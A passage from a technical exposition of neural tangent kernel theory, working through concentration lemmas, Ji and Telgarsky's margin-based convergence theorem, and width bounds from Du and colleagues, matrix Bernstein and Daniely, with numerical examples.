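| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 2 | 800 (0.08%) | 0.001 |

As the width grows, more neurons flip, but they make up a smaller share of the total. At m = 10,000, a flipped neuron changes the output by at most 0.02/√m = 0.0002. About half of the 80 flips raise the output and the rest lower it, so their net effect is about 0.001, well below the sampling error.

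As with random features, the error is larger for some inputs than for a typical one. The mean of the 10,000 initial weight vectors is not exactly zero. For d = 100, its length is about √(d/m) = 0.1. An input halfway between β and the direction of this mean activates nearly 53 percent of the neurons, which makes the error about 0.04.

### Three lemmas about the initial draw

For classification, the target only has to put each example on the correct side of the decision boundary, so Ji and Telgarsky start from a map v of length at most 1 with margin γ. Three lemmas then describe the random initialization. The numbers below again assume m = 10,000 neurons, n = 1,000 examples and a failure probability of δ = 0.01 for each lemma.

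Lemma 2.3 shows that the target displacement keeps most of its margin. For example i, the displacement contributes

(1/m) Σ y_i (v(w_s)·x_i) 1[w_s·x_i > 0]

in the direction of the correct label. Each term lies between −1 and 1, because neither v(w_s) nor x_i is longer than 1, and its expected value is at least γ. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound therefore apply as before, and with probability at least 1 − δ no example loses more than √(2 ln(n/δ)/m) = 0.048 of its margin. Keeping at least half the margin takes 8 ln(n/δ)/γ² neurons, about 370 for γ = 0.5 and 9,200 for γ = 0.1.

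If a unit vector u separates the examples linearly with margin γ₀, then setting v(w) = u for all w gives a margin of γ₀/2, because only half the neurons are active on any example. The map v can also vary with w, and it must do so if no linear function separates the labels.

Lemma 2.4 limits the number of neurons that start close to their switching points. The number w_s·x_i is a standard Gaussian, whose density is nowhere above 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The chance that it lies within a distance r of zero is therefore at most 0.8r. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the count, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ the share of such neurons is at most

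0.8r + √(ln(n/δ)/(2m))

for every example at once. For r = 0.01 this is 0.008 + 0.024, or 320 neurons, although the expected number is only 80. The second term is so large because Hoeffding's inequality ignores how rare the event is. Bernstein's inequality, which takes the small variance into account, would lower the bound to about 130.

If no neuron moves farther than r, only these neurons can flip. Each flip changes the average in Lemma 2.3 by at most 1/m, so the flips reduce the margin by at most 0.032, and a margin of at least γ − 0.08 remains after both losses. Because the lemma concerns only the initial positions, this holds for any movements of at most r, including those that training produces.

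Lemma 2.5 shows that if m is at least 25 ln(2n/δ), which is 305 here, then with probability at least 1 − δ every initial output is at most √(2 ln(4n/δ)) = 5.1 in absolute value. The output at x_i is the inner product of the signs a with a vector h, whose entries are σ(w_s·x_i)/√m. The squared length of h averages 1/2, so its average length is at most 0.71. Changing the Gaussian weights changes the length of h by at most 1/√m times the size of the change, so by Gaussian concentration the length is close to its average with high probability. For m this large, the length exceeds 1 at one or more examples with probability at most δ/2. The signs are independent of h, so when the length is at most 1 at every example, Hoeffding's inequality gives the bound on all the outputs, except with probability at most δ/2.

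Extra width reduces the deviations in the first two lemmas but not the initial output, so the target must be large enough to outweigh that output. Suppose γ = 0.5 and every example should end with an output of at least 1 on the correct side, with the switches frozen. Multiplying all displacements by λ achieves this if 0.452λ ≥ 1 + 5.1, so λ of about 13.5 is enough. The Frobenius norm can then reach 13.5, and a neuron may have to move by 0.135. Ji and Telgarsky scale up the target weights in their training theorem for the same reason.

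### Why a bound on each neuron is needed

A bound on the Frobenius norm limits the total movement of the weights but allows a few neurons to make most of it. This matters for ReLU neurons because the ones that move far may be those closest to their switching points.

In a network with m = 10,000 hidden neurons, about 100 are inactive on a given input x, lie within 0.05 of switching on, and have output weight +1. Moving each of these by 0.1 towards x, and no others, changes the weights by √(100 · 0.01) = 1 in Frobenius norm. The frozen network's output at x stays the same because these neurons remain switched off in it. In the real network all 100 switch on and raise the output by about 0.075. If no neuron may move farther than 0.01, only about 20 inactive neurons with positive output weights can be switched on, and moving them by 0.01 towards x raises the output by about 0.001.

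Telgarsky's *Deep learning theory lecture notes* (2021) prove what a Frobenius bound B guarantees without any limit on single neurons. Pick a threshold r. Every neuron that moves farther than r adds more than r² to the squared norm, so there are at most B²/r² of them. The others can flip only if they start within r of their switching points, and about rm neurons or fewer do so. With r = B^(2/3)/m^(1/3), both counts equal B^(2/3) m^(2/3). Adding up the largest possible effect of these neurons shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every change of Frobenius norm at most B leaves the real and the frozen network within

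(2B^(4/3) + B ln(1/δ)^(1/4))/m^(1/6)

of each other at a given input. For B = 1, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.75. If every neuron also stays within 1/√m of its start, the argument of Lemma 2.4 gives 0.023 instead, and this bound shrinks like 1/√m. The Frobenius bound alone would need about 10 trillion neurons to guarantee 0.023. Its slow rate is not just a weakness of the proof, since the error in the example above also shrinks like m^(−1/6) when one picks the worst neurons at each width.

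The kink in the ReLU causes this difficulty. For comparison, Sutherland (2024), in *Neural Tangent Kernels*, treats smooth activations. If the slope of the activation changes at a rate of at most κ, the error is at most κB²/(2√m) for inputs of length 1. This bound is 0.005 when κ = B = 1 and m = 10,000, and it holds for any initial weights, however unevenly the neurons move.

A proof that starts with only a kernel-norm bound can still obtain a bound for each neuron, but doing so can reduce the margin or add approximation error. Suppose the examples have margin γ₁ for some map whose root mean square is 1. Ji and Telgarsky show that the best such map is a weighted average of the examples' tangent features, with the labels as signs, divided by γ₁, so no v(w) is longer than 1/γ₁. Multiplying the map by γ₁ brings every length down to at most 1 and the margin down to γ₁², so a margin of 0.1 becomes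 0.01. This is a worst case, and a map built by hand for a particular task often does better. When the task is to approximate a function, one can also set v to zero wherever it is longer than some limit. Ji, Telgarsky and Xian calculate that the resulting error is at most √2 E[‖v(w)‖²] divided by the limit.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018), in *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, use a measure between the two norms, the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers of the neurons' movements. It penalises concentrated movement more than the Frobenius norm does. For three-layer networks, they add a penalty on this measure to the loss, although they observe that in practice the movement spreads across the neurons without the penalty.

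### Starting from an output of zero

The linear example left out the network's initial output, which is about 0.7 in size. The displacements add β·x to this output, so the sum differs from β·x by about 0.7. Sutherland mentions symmetric initial weights as a remedy. One draws m/2 hidden weight vectors, gives each to two neurons, and assigns the two neurons opposite output weights. Their contributions cancel exactly, so the initial output is zero at every input.

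Once the weights move, the two neurons in a pair no longer cancel. Their displacements a_s v(w_s)/√m have opposite signs, and so do their output weights, so their contributions to the change in output add up. Pairing leaves the expected value of the kernel at initialisation unchanged. In the classification example, λ no longer has to make up for an initial output of 5.1, so a λ of 2.3 is enough, compared with 13.5 for the unpaired network. However, the paired network contains only 5,000 independent draws. This raises the deviation in Lemma 2.3 from 0.048 to 0.068, which the figure of 2.3 already includes, and the standard error for the linear target from 0.01 to 0.014.

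Multiplying the network's output by a small constant also shrinks the initial output. A constant of 0.1 reduces it to about 0.07, but the neurons then have to move ten times as far to produce the same change in output. For the linear target at m = 10,000, each would move by 0.2 instead of 0.02, and about 8 percent of the switches would flip at x = β.

### Maps for curved functions

Constant maps produce only linear functions. To represent a smooth function of a single direction, φ(w*·x) with w* of length 1, Allen-Zhu and colleagues construct a map that moves only one coordinate of each weight vector. They assume that the last coordinate of every input is 1/2 and displace each neuron's initial weights by (0, …, 0, 2h), so an active neuron contributes h and an inactive one contributes nothing. The value of h depends on the neuron's bias and on the inner product of its initial weights with w*.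 They prove that a suitable h makes the average of these contributions match φ to any chosen accuracy.

The bounds on h depend on the power series of φ, not on the number of input coordinates. One constant limits the largest value of h and determines the width. A smaller constant limits the root mean square of h and determines the number of examples. For sines, exponentials and low-degree polynomials, the smaller constant does not grow as the error shrinks. Both constants are large in absolute terms because their definitions contain a factor for which the paper suggests a value like 10,000.

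Ji and colleagues treat arbitrary continuous functions on inputs of length at most 1. They append a constant 1 to every input, which gives each neuron a bias b, and they build v in four steps:

1. They blur the target slightly by averaging it over a small Gaussian neighbourhood of each point. This barely changes a continuous function but removes its fastest oscillations.
2. They write the blurred function as a sum of waves, its Fourier transform. Each wave is a cosine of w·x plus a shift, for some frequency vector w, and has a strength |f̂(w)|.
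3. They build each wave from steps, using the fact that cos(z) − cos(0) is minus the integral of sin(b) from 0 to z. Each b in this integral contributes a step, which is 0 until z reaches b and then stays at a fixed height. The indicator 1[w·x + b ≥ 0] is such a step, and it is also the switch of a neuron with weights w and bias b. The target thus becomes a constant plus a weighted sum of switches, with some weight p(w, b) on each.
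4. They turn the weighted sum into an average over Gaussian neurons by dividing p by the Gaussian density of (w, b). The map is v(w, b) = (0, …, 0, p/density), with an extra term for the constant. Because the last input coordinate is 1, moving only the bias is enough.

The last step divides by the Gaussian density, which is tiny for large weights, so the quotient there is huge. Dividing directly leads to a width of order 1/δ^(O(d/δ)), where δ is now a distance instead of a failure probability. For a chosen error ε, δ is small enough that the target changes by at most ε between any two points within δ of each other. For a function with slope at most 1, δ can equal ε.

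Blurring improves the rate, because the strengths |f̂(w)| then fall off in a Gaussian shape as well. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not affect a switch, so the proof can rescale the waves until their Gaussian has the same width as that of the initial weights. The two nearly cancel, and the proof drops the few remaining neurons with very large weights. The resulting width, up to constants and logarithms, is

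d^(5d+9)/(ε^10 δ^(10(d+1))),

or roughly 1/δ^(10d). A network of this width comes within about ε√d of the target at a typical input. No neuron has to move farther than about 1 at this width, and making the network 10,000 times wider lowers the limit to 0.01.

For a full ReLU network, whose hidden weights may lie anywhere, nearly the same proof gives a width of d^(d+2)/(ε² δ^(2d+2)), or roughly 1/δ^(2d). With one input coordinate, a slope of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 10^30 neurons for the linearised network and 10^6 for the full one. The full network's width is smaller because the proof samples its neurons in proportion to |p|, a distribution fitted to the target, so the width depends on the total of |p| instead of the largest ratio of p to the Gaussian density. The proof shows that good weights exist, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would find them.

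Both rates are upper bounds, so the true rates may not differ. The extra powers of 1/δ come from the bias b. Rescaling matches the Gaussians for w but leaves a factor exp(b²/2) from the density of b, and the proof bounds this factor by its largest value. Ji and colleagues also cite an analysis by Bach in which random features approximate functions of bounded slope on the sphere with only about 1/δ^(d/2) neurons, but that analysis does not require the hidden weights to stay near their initial values. Lower bounds of the same order hold for two-layer networks in general. Ji and colleagues leave open whether the linearised network needs more neurons than the full one.

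## Why does gradient descent do as well as the target weights?

While the current loss is clearly higher than the loss of the target weights, each step of gradient descent brings the weights closer to the target weights. The distance between them starts at a finite value and cannot fall below zero, so training cannot spend many steps at a much higher loss than that of the target weights. This holds even though gradient descent does not use the target weights, which are constructed only for the proof.

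### The inequality for a convex loss

Write R(W) for the loss at weights W, W_t for the weights after t steps and W* for any fixed target weights. Gradient descent sets W_{t+1} = W_t − ηG_t, where G_t is the gradient of R at W_t. Expanding the square gives

‖W_{t+1} − W*‖² = ‖W_t − W*‖² − 2η⟨G_t, W_t − W*⟩ + η²‖G_t‖².

A convex loss never falls below its tangent plane at W_t, so the inner product is at least R(W_t) − R(W*). Therefore

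‖W_{t+1} − W*‖² ≤ ‖W_t − W*‖² − 2η(R(W_t) − R(W*)) + η²‖G_t‖².

Suppose η = 0.1, the gradient has length at most 1, the current loss is 0.30 and the target weights have a loss of 0.05. One step then lowers the squared distance to the target weights by at least 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. The distance keeps falling until the current loss is within 0.05 of the target weights' loss.

Adding up the inequality over T steps cancels all the distances except the first and the last, and the last is not negative. If no gradient is longer than G, the average loss during training satisfies

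(1/T) Σ R(W_t) ≤ R(W*) + ‖W_0 − W*‖²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

For a starting distance of 10, G = 1, T = 10,000 and η = 0.1, the last two terms are 0.05 each, so the average loss exceeds that of the target weights by at most 0.1.

The inequality holds for every W* at once, so it compares training with even the best possible target weights. The derivation also allows the loss to change between steps. If step t uses its own convex loss R_t, the same bound holds with Σ R_t(W_t) on the left and Σ R_t(W*) on the right. This is required for stochastic gradient descent, because each step uses a different example, and for proofs about neural networks, because the features drift during training.

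### Training both layers with tiny steps

Theorem 3.2 of Yehudai and Shamir applies the inequality to the output weights while SGD trains both layers. They omit the factor 1/√m and use the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which is convex in the output weights u for any fixed hidden weights. When the hidden weights change, this convex function is slightly different at the next step, but the inequality still applies.

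The theorem assumes an activation σ with slope at most L and σ(0) at most L, initial output weights of norm at most 1/√m, and a matrix of initial hidden weights of norm at most √m. For a constant C of at least 1, SGD with step size ε/(8m) runs for 4C²/ε² steps on a network of width

m ≥ 64C⁶L²/ε⁴.

Then for any target output weights u* of norm at most C/√m, gradient descent reaches, at some step, an expected loss at most ε above that of u* with the initial hidden weights. If the network's output is scaled by 1/√m, the target weights have norm C and the output weights have step size ε/8 at any width.

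The width formula comes from bounding how much the drift of the hidden weights can change the loss at the target weights. Over all the steps, this drift changes the vector of the m neurons' outputs at an input by at most 8LC²/ε. Since the target weights have norm C/√m, the loss changes by at most 8LC³/(ε√m), which is no more than ε once m reaches 64C⁶L²/ε⁴.

For C = 10, ε = 0.1 and L = 1, the theorem requires 640 billion neurons and 40,000 steps. But with these constants its proof gives a bound of only 4ε, and Yehudai and Shamir leave the rescaling to the reader. Replacing ε with ε/4 raises the requirement to about 1.6 × 10^14 neurons and 640,000 steps.

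This argument depends on the initial weights only through their norms. The random draw otherwise matters only for the separate claim that some u* of small norm represents the target function. Yehudai and Shamir note that their optimisation analysis resembles Daniely's earlier one.

### A linear model that changes at every step

When gradient descent trains the hidden weights, the loss is not convex in them, and the inequality does not apply directly. Ji and Telgarsky get around this with the on/off form of the ReLU network, in which the output at W_t is exactly

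f(x_i; W_t) = ⟨∇f(x_i; W_t), W_t⟩.

They therefore define, for each step t, a linear model whose switches have their settings at step t, not their initial ones:

f_t(x_i; W) = ⟨∇f(x_i; W_t), W⟩.

At W = W_t this model has the same outputs as the network and the same gradient. One step of gradient descent on the network is thus also one step on the linear model, whose logistic loss R_t(W) is convex in W. Lemma 2.6 states the resulting inequality for any W* and any step size η of at most 1:

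ηR(W_t) ≤ ‖W_t − W*‖² − ‖W_{t+1} − W*‖² + 2ηR_t(W*).

The squared gradient has disappeared because the logistic loss flattens as it falls. Let q(W) be the average size of the loss's slope over the examples, which is 1/(1 + exp(y f(x))) for a single example. The gradient's norm is at most q, and q is at most 1 and at most the loss. For instance, an output of 3 with the correct sign has a loss of 0.049 and a slope of size 0.047. Therefore η²‖G_t‖² is at most ηR(W_t), and adding it to the term −2ηR(W_t) in the original inequality leaves at most −ηR(W_t).

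Summing over T steps now gives an average loss of at most ‖W_0 − W*‖²/(ηT) plus twice the average of R_t(W*). The step size can stay at 1 instead of shrinking as T grows. If the target weights have almost no loss and are at a distance of 10 from W_0, reaching an average loss of 0.1 takes 1,000 steps instead of 10,000. Because the bound doubles the loss of the target weights, the lemma is most useful when they fit the examples almost perfectly. The slower bound also suits tasks in which even the best target weights make errors.

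The same lemma holds for SGD, with the loss on the one example drawn at step t in place of the average loss.

### A circular argument and its solution

Lemma 2.6 evaluates the target weights with the current switches, but the proof constructs those weights for the initial switches. If many switches flip, R_t(W*) may be large, and the bound on the training loss becomes useless. Few switches flip if no neuron moves far, and the neurons move little if the loss falls quickly. But the proof that the loss falls quickly assumes that R_t(W*) is small, so the argument is circular. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) describes the same problem in proofs about kernels, where a stable kernel requires bounded movement, bounded movement requires falling error, and the proof that the error falls relies on a stable kernel.

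The solution is a proof by contradiction. Choose a limit r, and suppose that some neuron moves farther than r from its start during the first T steps. Let t₁ be the first step at which this has happened. Before t₁, every neuron was within r of its start, so few switches had flipped and the target weights had a small loss at each step. The weights at t₁ are the initial weights plus the earlier updates, and Lemma 2.6 limits the size of those updates. If the resulting bound on each neuron's movement is at most r, no neuron can have moved farther than r by step t₁, which contradicts the choice of t₁. So no neuron moves farther than r in the first T steps.

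The argument works only if the r assumed before t₁ is the same r concluded at t₁, and this step of the proof requires a large width.

Zhu checked a version of this argument in the proof assistant Lean, for two-layer networks with a smooth activation such as tanh, the squared loss and training in continuous time. The final proof derives the bound on each neuron's movement, which an earlier version assumed. It uses the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to show that the error falls, rather than a comparison with target weights.

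### Ji and Telgarsky's theorem

For classification, let U be the matrix of target displacements a_s v(w_s)/√m for a map v with margin γ. Ji and Telgarsky choose W* = W_0 + λU, so the distance from the start is at most λ. Their Theorem 2.2 sets

λ = 4(√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))/γ

and requires a width of at least 4096λ²/γ⁶ and a step size η of at most 1. With probability at least 1 − 3δ over the initial weights, the average training loss over the first T = 2λ²/(ηε) steps, rounded up, is then at most ε. During these steps no neuron moves farther than 4λ/(γ√m) from its start.

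For γ = 0.1, n = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, the square root is 5.08 and ln(4/ε) is 5.99, so λ = 4 · 11.07/0.1, or about 443. The theorem then requires about 8 × 10^14 neurons and, with η = 1, about 39 million steps. No neuron's weight vector moves farther than 0.000625, although each starts with a length of about 10 if d = 100. The loss is at most 0.01 in at least one step. A misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, so at that step the network misclassifies at most 14 of the 1,000 training examples.

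To prove the theorem, Ji and Telgarsky first show that W* has a small loss under the current switches as long as no neuron has passed the limit r = 4λ/(γ√m). The output of the linear model at W*, counted as positive when it has the correct sign, is the sum of three parts:

- The initial network's output may have the wrong sign, but by the lemma on initial outputs it is at most 5.1 in size.
- The flipped switches change what the initial weights contribute to the output, by at most λγ/2 = 22.1.
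- The displacement λU keeps a margin of at least 3γ/4 under the current switches, so it adds at least 3λγ/4 = 33.2.

The total is at least 33.2 − 22.1 − 5.1 = 6.0, which is ln(4/ε), so the loss of W* is at most ε/4 = 0.0025. By Lemma 2.6, η times the sum of the training losses is at most λ² + 2ηT·ε/4. Both terms equal λ², up to the rounding of T. Dividing by ηT shows that the average loss is at most ε, with half of this bound coming from the initial distance and half from the loss of the target weights.

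The second of the three parts determines the width. Each flipped neuron started within r of its switching point, so it changes the initial weights' contribution by at most r/√m. The lemma on neurons near their switching points limits the number of flips to m(r + γ²/16). Multiplying the two and writing S = r√m gives a total change of at most

S²/√m + Sγ²/16.

With S = 4λ/γ, the second term is λγ/4. The first term is no larger than that only if √m is at least 64λ/γ³, which is about 28 million here. Squaring this bound gives the theorem's width.

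The concentration lemmas need far fewer neurons, about 15 million for the same γ, n and δ. The rest of the width is there to cover the worst case, in which every flip pushes the output in the wrong direction. Zhu's explicit widths show a similar gap. For 16 training examples, concentration requires about 200 million neurons, but keeping the kernel stable during training requires at least 2.5 × 10^15.

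The theorem's width is nonetheless polylogarithmic in n, 1/δ and 1/ε. Raising n from 1,000 to a million increases it by 23 percent, and lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles it. Almost all of its size comes from the margin. Because λ contains a factor 1/γ, the width grows like 1/γ⁸, so doubling the margin from 0.1 to 0.2 would divide the width by 256, to about 3 × 10^12.

### Why the width contains no power of 1/ε

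A single step moves a neuron by at most ηq(W_t)/√m. Over the whole run it moves by at most S/√m, if S is now any upper bound on the sum of ηq(W_t) over the steps. Repeating the calculation for a general S gives a required width of

16S⁴/(λ²γ²),

so any looseness in S enters the width to the fourth power.

Bounding every q by 1 gives S = ηT, or 39 million in the example. Because the number of steps T grows like 1/ε, this bound puts a factor of 1/ε⁴ into the width. According to Ji and Telgarsky, earlier analyses used the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the sum of t numbers by √t times the square root of the sum of their squares. The factor √t becomes t² in the width, which is a factor of 1/ε² when t is of order 1/ε.

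Ji and Telgarsky bound the sum by measuring how far training has moved the weights in the direction of U. Every example has a margin of at least 3γ/4 under the current switches, so each step increases the inner product ⟨W_t − W_0, U⟩ by at least (3γ/4)·ηq(W_t). By Lemma 2.6 the weights stay within √2·λ of W*, which is at most λ from W_0, so the inner product never exceeds (1 + √2)λ. Dividing by 3γ/4 shows that the sum is at most about 3.2λ/γ, which is below the 4λ/γ that the theorem allows. The error level ε enters this bound only through the logarithm in λ.

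In the example, the sum is at most about 17,700 over 39 million steps. The weights therefore move no farther than they could in 17,700 steps at the steepest possible slope, because most steps happen when the loss is already low and the gradients are small. Albert Novikoff used q, for a different loss, in a 1962 proof that the perceptron converges.

Removing the powers of 1/ε does not require the margin. Since q never exceeds the loss, Lemma 2.6 alone bounds the sum by 2λ², or about 392,000, which also depends on ε only through logarithms. But this bound is 22 times as large as 4λ/γ, and because the width scales with the fourth power of the bound, it would be about 240,000 times as large.

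### Other versions of the comparison

Allen-Zhu and colleagues used an earlier form of the argument in 2018. They compare the real network with the frozen-switch network that has the same trained weights, which they call a pseudo-network. The pseudo-network's loss is convex, so the distance inequality applies to it. But SGD follows the gradients of the real network, so they need a coupling lemma to show that the two gradients stay close. The difference between the gradients adds an error term to the inequality. This term is the largest distance of any neuron from its target, times the sum over neurons of the lengths of the gradient differences.

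To control this term, they bound each neuron's movement by the number of steps times the largest possible gradient, much as Yehudai and Shamir do. The number of steps grows like 1/ε², and the width is polynomial in 1/ε. They guarantee that the average loss comes within ε of the best loss in the class of target functions, so the result also covers target functions that do not fit the data perfectly. Ji and Telgarsky's proof needs no such error term because their linear model has exactly the network's gradient at every step, so the flipped switches affect only the loss of the target weights.

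The exact identity between the network and a linear model is special to two layers. For deep ReLU networks, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, show instead that the network is almost linear near its initial weights. Within a distance B of the start, the error is of order B^(4/3)/m^(1/6), up to factors that depend on the depth and on logarithms, the same rate as in Telgarsky's Frobenius-norm bound for two layers. The distance inequality survives with a factor 3 in place of 2 in front of the target weights' loss. Their width condition contains the fourth power of

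F = ‖W_0 − W*‖² + 3ηT·R(W*),

so when the target weights have almost no loss, doubling their distance from the start multiplies the required width by 256.

For smooth activations, *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width* (2023) bounds the curvature of the loss instead of counting the units that switch on or off. A convex loss has no negative curvature in any direction. For inputs of length 1, the curvature of the network's loss is at least −κR(W)/√m in every direction, where R(W) is the loss and κ limits how fast the activation's slope changes. With κ = 1 and m = 10,000, this bound is −0.005 at a loss of 0.5 and −0.0001 at a loss of 0.01. The loss therefore becomes closer to convex as training reduces it, and the proof can bound the error from the remaining non-convexity in terms of the loss itself.

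## How wide must the network be?

The proofs above compare gradient descent with target weights, so the width they require depends on how small those weights can be. Another kind of proof tracks the network's predictions on the n training inputs, without using target weights, and shows that they approach the labels, whatever the labels are. The required width then depends mainly on the inputs.

### Following the predictions

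In the analysis by Du and colleagues, the vector u of predictions obeys du/dt = H(y − u). Entry (i, j) of H is x_i·x_j times the share of neurons active on both x_i and x_j. H is therefore the Gram matrix of the tangent features, meaning that each entry is the inner product of the features of two training inputs. At initialisation, H approaches H^∞ as the width goes to infinity.

A symmetric matrix like H stretches vectors by different factors in n perpendicular directions, and these factors are its eigenvalues. The smallest one limits how slowly the error can fall. Write λ₀ for the smallest eigenvalue of H^∞. If the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ₀/2 during training, then

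d/dt ‖y − u‖² = −2(y − u)·H(y − u) ≤ −λ₀‖y − u‖²,

and the squared error at time t is at most exp(−λ₀t) times its initial value. For two inputs 60 degrees apart, H^∞ has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/6 off it. Its eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3, so the squared error at least halves every 2.1 units of time.

Du and colleagues prove the same result for gradient descent with a step size η of order λ₀/n². Each step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2. The number of steps needed to reach error ε therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, and the required width does not depend on ε.

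The diagonal entries of H^∞ are 1/2, so λ₀ is never larger than 1/2, and similar inputs make it much smaller. Two inputs one degree apart push it below 0.003, however well the other inputs are spread. Adding examples can never raise λ₀. Kim, Lozano and Yang (2020), in *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks*, computed it for growing samples of two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR10, and saw no growth. Ji and Telgarsky quote a lower bound by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi. If every input is at least a distance θ from every other input and from that input's negative, λ₀ is at least θ/(100n²). With 1,000 examples and θ = 1, this bound is only 10^−8.

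### Concentration and drift

The smallest eigenvalue of H can fall below λ₀/2 for two reasons. The random draw of the initial weights makes H differ from H^∞ before training starts, and H then changes during training as neurons switch on or off. Du and colleagues allow each effect to lower the eigenvalue by at most λ₀/4.

A bound on the error from the draw follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Each entry of the initial H is an average of m independent terms, each within an interval of length at most 1. With the union bound over n² entries, no entry is off by more than √(ln(2n²/δ)/(2m)), with probability at least 1 − δ. An error of t in every entry shifts no eigenvalue by more than nt. The shift is therefore at most λ₀/4 if

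m ≥ 8n² ln(2n²/δ)/λ₀².

For n = 1,000, λ₀ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 15 billion neurons.

Controlling the drift requires a far wider network. Suppose no neuron moves farther than r. The chance that a given neuron can flip at a given input is then at most 0.8r, so an entry of H changes by at most 1.6r on average, and all n² changes add up to at most 1.6n²r on average. By Markov's inequality, the total is at most 1.6n²r/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound stays below λ₀/4 only if r is no larger than 0.157δλ₀/n², which is 1.6 × 10^−10 in the example.

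How far do the neurons actually move? Because the error falls exponentially, each one moves by at most

2√n‖y − u(0)‖/(λ₀√m).

(Du and colleagues omit the factor 2, which does not affect the order of the width.) For labels ±1, ‖y − u(0)‖² averages 1.5n, and Markov's inequality bounds it by 1.5n/δ. The movement stays below r once the width is of order

n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

With the constants included, the example requires about 2 × 10^30 neurons. The argument is circular in the same way as the comparison proof, and a proof by contradiction again removes the circularity.

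Of the six powers of n, four come from the limit on r, one from adding up the gradients of n examples and one from the initial error. The whole factor of 1/δ³, which is a million here, comes from Markov's inequality. Du and colleagues chose simple inequalities like this one to keep the proof short, and expected sharper ones to reduce the required width. In their experiments, with 1,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions and random labels, wider networks trained faster, flipped a smaller share of switches and moved each neuron less. These results fit the proof's mechanism but give little evidence about whether the network must be as wide as the theorem requires.

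In 2019 Arora and colleagues extended the theorem to initial weights with any standard deviation κ. As Kim and colleagues restate it, the width must be at least of the order of the larger of

n⁶/(λ₀⁴κ²δ³) and (n²/λ₀²) ln(n/δ).

The first expression covers the drift, and the second covers the concentration. Only the drift depends on κ. Neurons with smaller initial weights start closer to their switching points, so they must move less to stay active on the same inputs.

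### Matrix Bernstein

Bounding the entries of H one by one gives a looser bound than necessary, because it allows for all n² errors reinforcing one another. The matrix Bernstein inequality bounds the error in the whole matrix at once. The operator norm ‖X‖ of a matrix X is the largest factor by which X stretches any vector. Adding a symmetric matrix of norm t to another symmetric matrix changes each eigenvalue by at most t.

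Let X_1, …, X_m be independent random symmetric n-by-n matrices with mean zero and norm at most R. Then

P(‖Σ X_s‖ ≥ t) ≤ 2n · exp(−t²/(2v + 2Rt/3)), with v = ‖Σ E[X_s²]‖.

For n = 1 this is the ordinary Bernstein inequality. R bounds each neuron's contribution, and v measures how much the sum typically fluctuates. The factor n in front increases the required width only logarithmically in n.

To apply the inequality, let A_s be the matrix that neuron s contributes, with entry x_i·x_j if the neuron is active on both inputs and 0 otherwise, and set X_s = (A_s − H^∞)/m. The eigenvalues of A_s are non-negative and add up to the number of inputs on which the neuron is active, so ‖A_s‖ is at most n. This gives R = n/m and v ≤ n‖H^∞‖/m. Setting the probability equal to δ and solving for m gives

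m = (2n‖H^∞‖ + 2nt/3) · ln(2n/δ)/t².

If all the inputs are nearly identical, ‖H^∞‖ is close to n/2 and the required width is again of order n²/λ₀². If the inputs point in many different directions and n is no larger than d, ‖H^∞‖ is of order 1 and the required width falls to order n/λ₀². With ‖H^∞‖ = 1 and t = λ₀/4, the example requires 39 million neurons instead of 15 billion.

### Down to n/d neurons

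Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019) and Song and Yang (2019) reduced the total width required, including the part that accounts for drift. Song and Yang used a matrix Chernoff bound, a relative of matrix Bernstein for matrices without negative eigenvalues. In *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization*, Daniely (2019) calculates that both results require about n² parameters for inputs that look random, or about n²/d neurons, since each neuron has d hidden weights.

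Daniely reduced the required width to about n/d neurons, or n parameters, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the input dimension. The result applies to SGD on the hinge loss, with n random points on the sphere and random ±1 labels, and covers the ReLU and most other common activations. This width is close to the minimum, because a network needs about n parameters to memorise even slightly more than half of n random labels.

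Each neuron has d tangent features, which reduces the required width by a factor of d. The target is an average over neurons of (v(w)·x) 1[w·x > 0], as in the displacement maps above. With m neurons, the mean squared error at an input x is at most E[(v(w)·x)²]/m. This is at most M²/m, where M is the kernel norm, because (v(w)·x)² is at most ‖v(w)‖². If the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, the average of (v(w)·x)² over the inputs is only ‖v(w)‖²/d, so the mean squared error over the inputs is at most M²/(dm). For n random points, some function with M² of order n fits all the labels, so n/d neurons are enough for a constant error at a typical point.

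A small average error still allows mistakes on some examples, so applying the bound directly would require about n³ parameters to memorise every example. Daniely instead bounds the error at each training input separately, using the fact that random inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. This brings the count back to about n parameters.

For a million points in 1,000 dimensions, n/d is 1,000 neurons, while n²/d is a billion. But the logarithmic factors are very large. If n = d^c, the proof raises ln n to a power above 4c + 4. Here c = 2, so the power is at least 13 and this factor alone exceeds 10^14. The result therefore describes how the required width grows with n but does not give a usable width for a problem of this size.

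Daniely's theorem requires only the width needed for concentration. To keep the features fixed, the proof starts the output weights at ±B with a large B, and pairs the neurons so that the initial output is still zero. With output weights 100 times as large, each neuron needs to move only a hundredth as far to produce the same change in output. In the linear example with 10,000 neurons, each would move by 0.0002 instead of 0.02, and on average fewer than one switch would flip at x = β. Daniely shows that for a large enough B, polynomial in the other parameters, SGD on the network does nearly as well as SGD on its initial tangent features. The huge widths needed to limit drift therefore come from the usual scale of the output weights, not from the learning problem itself. Daniely leaves open whether the same width is enough with the usual initialisation.

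For random labels, the margin γ is at most of order 1/√n. Ji and Telgarsky's width bound grows like 1/γ⁸, so it then grows at least as fast as n⁴ and is no longer polylogarithmic.

### A proof checked by computer

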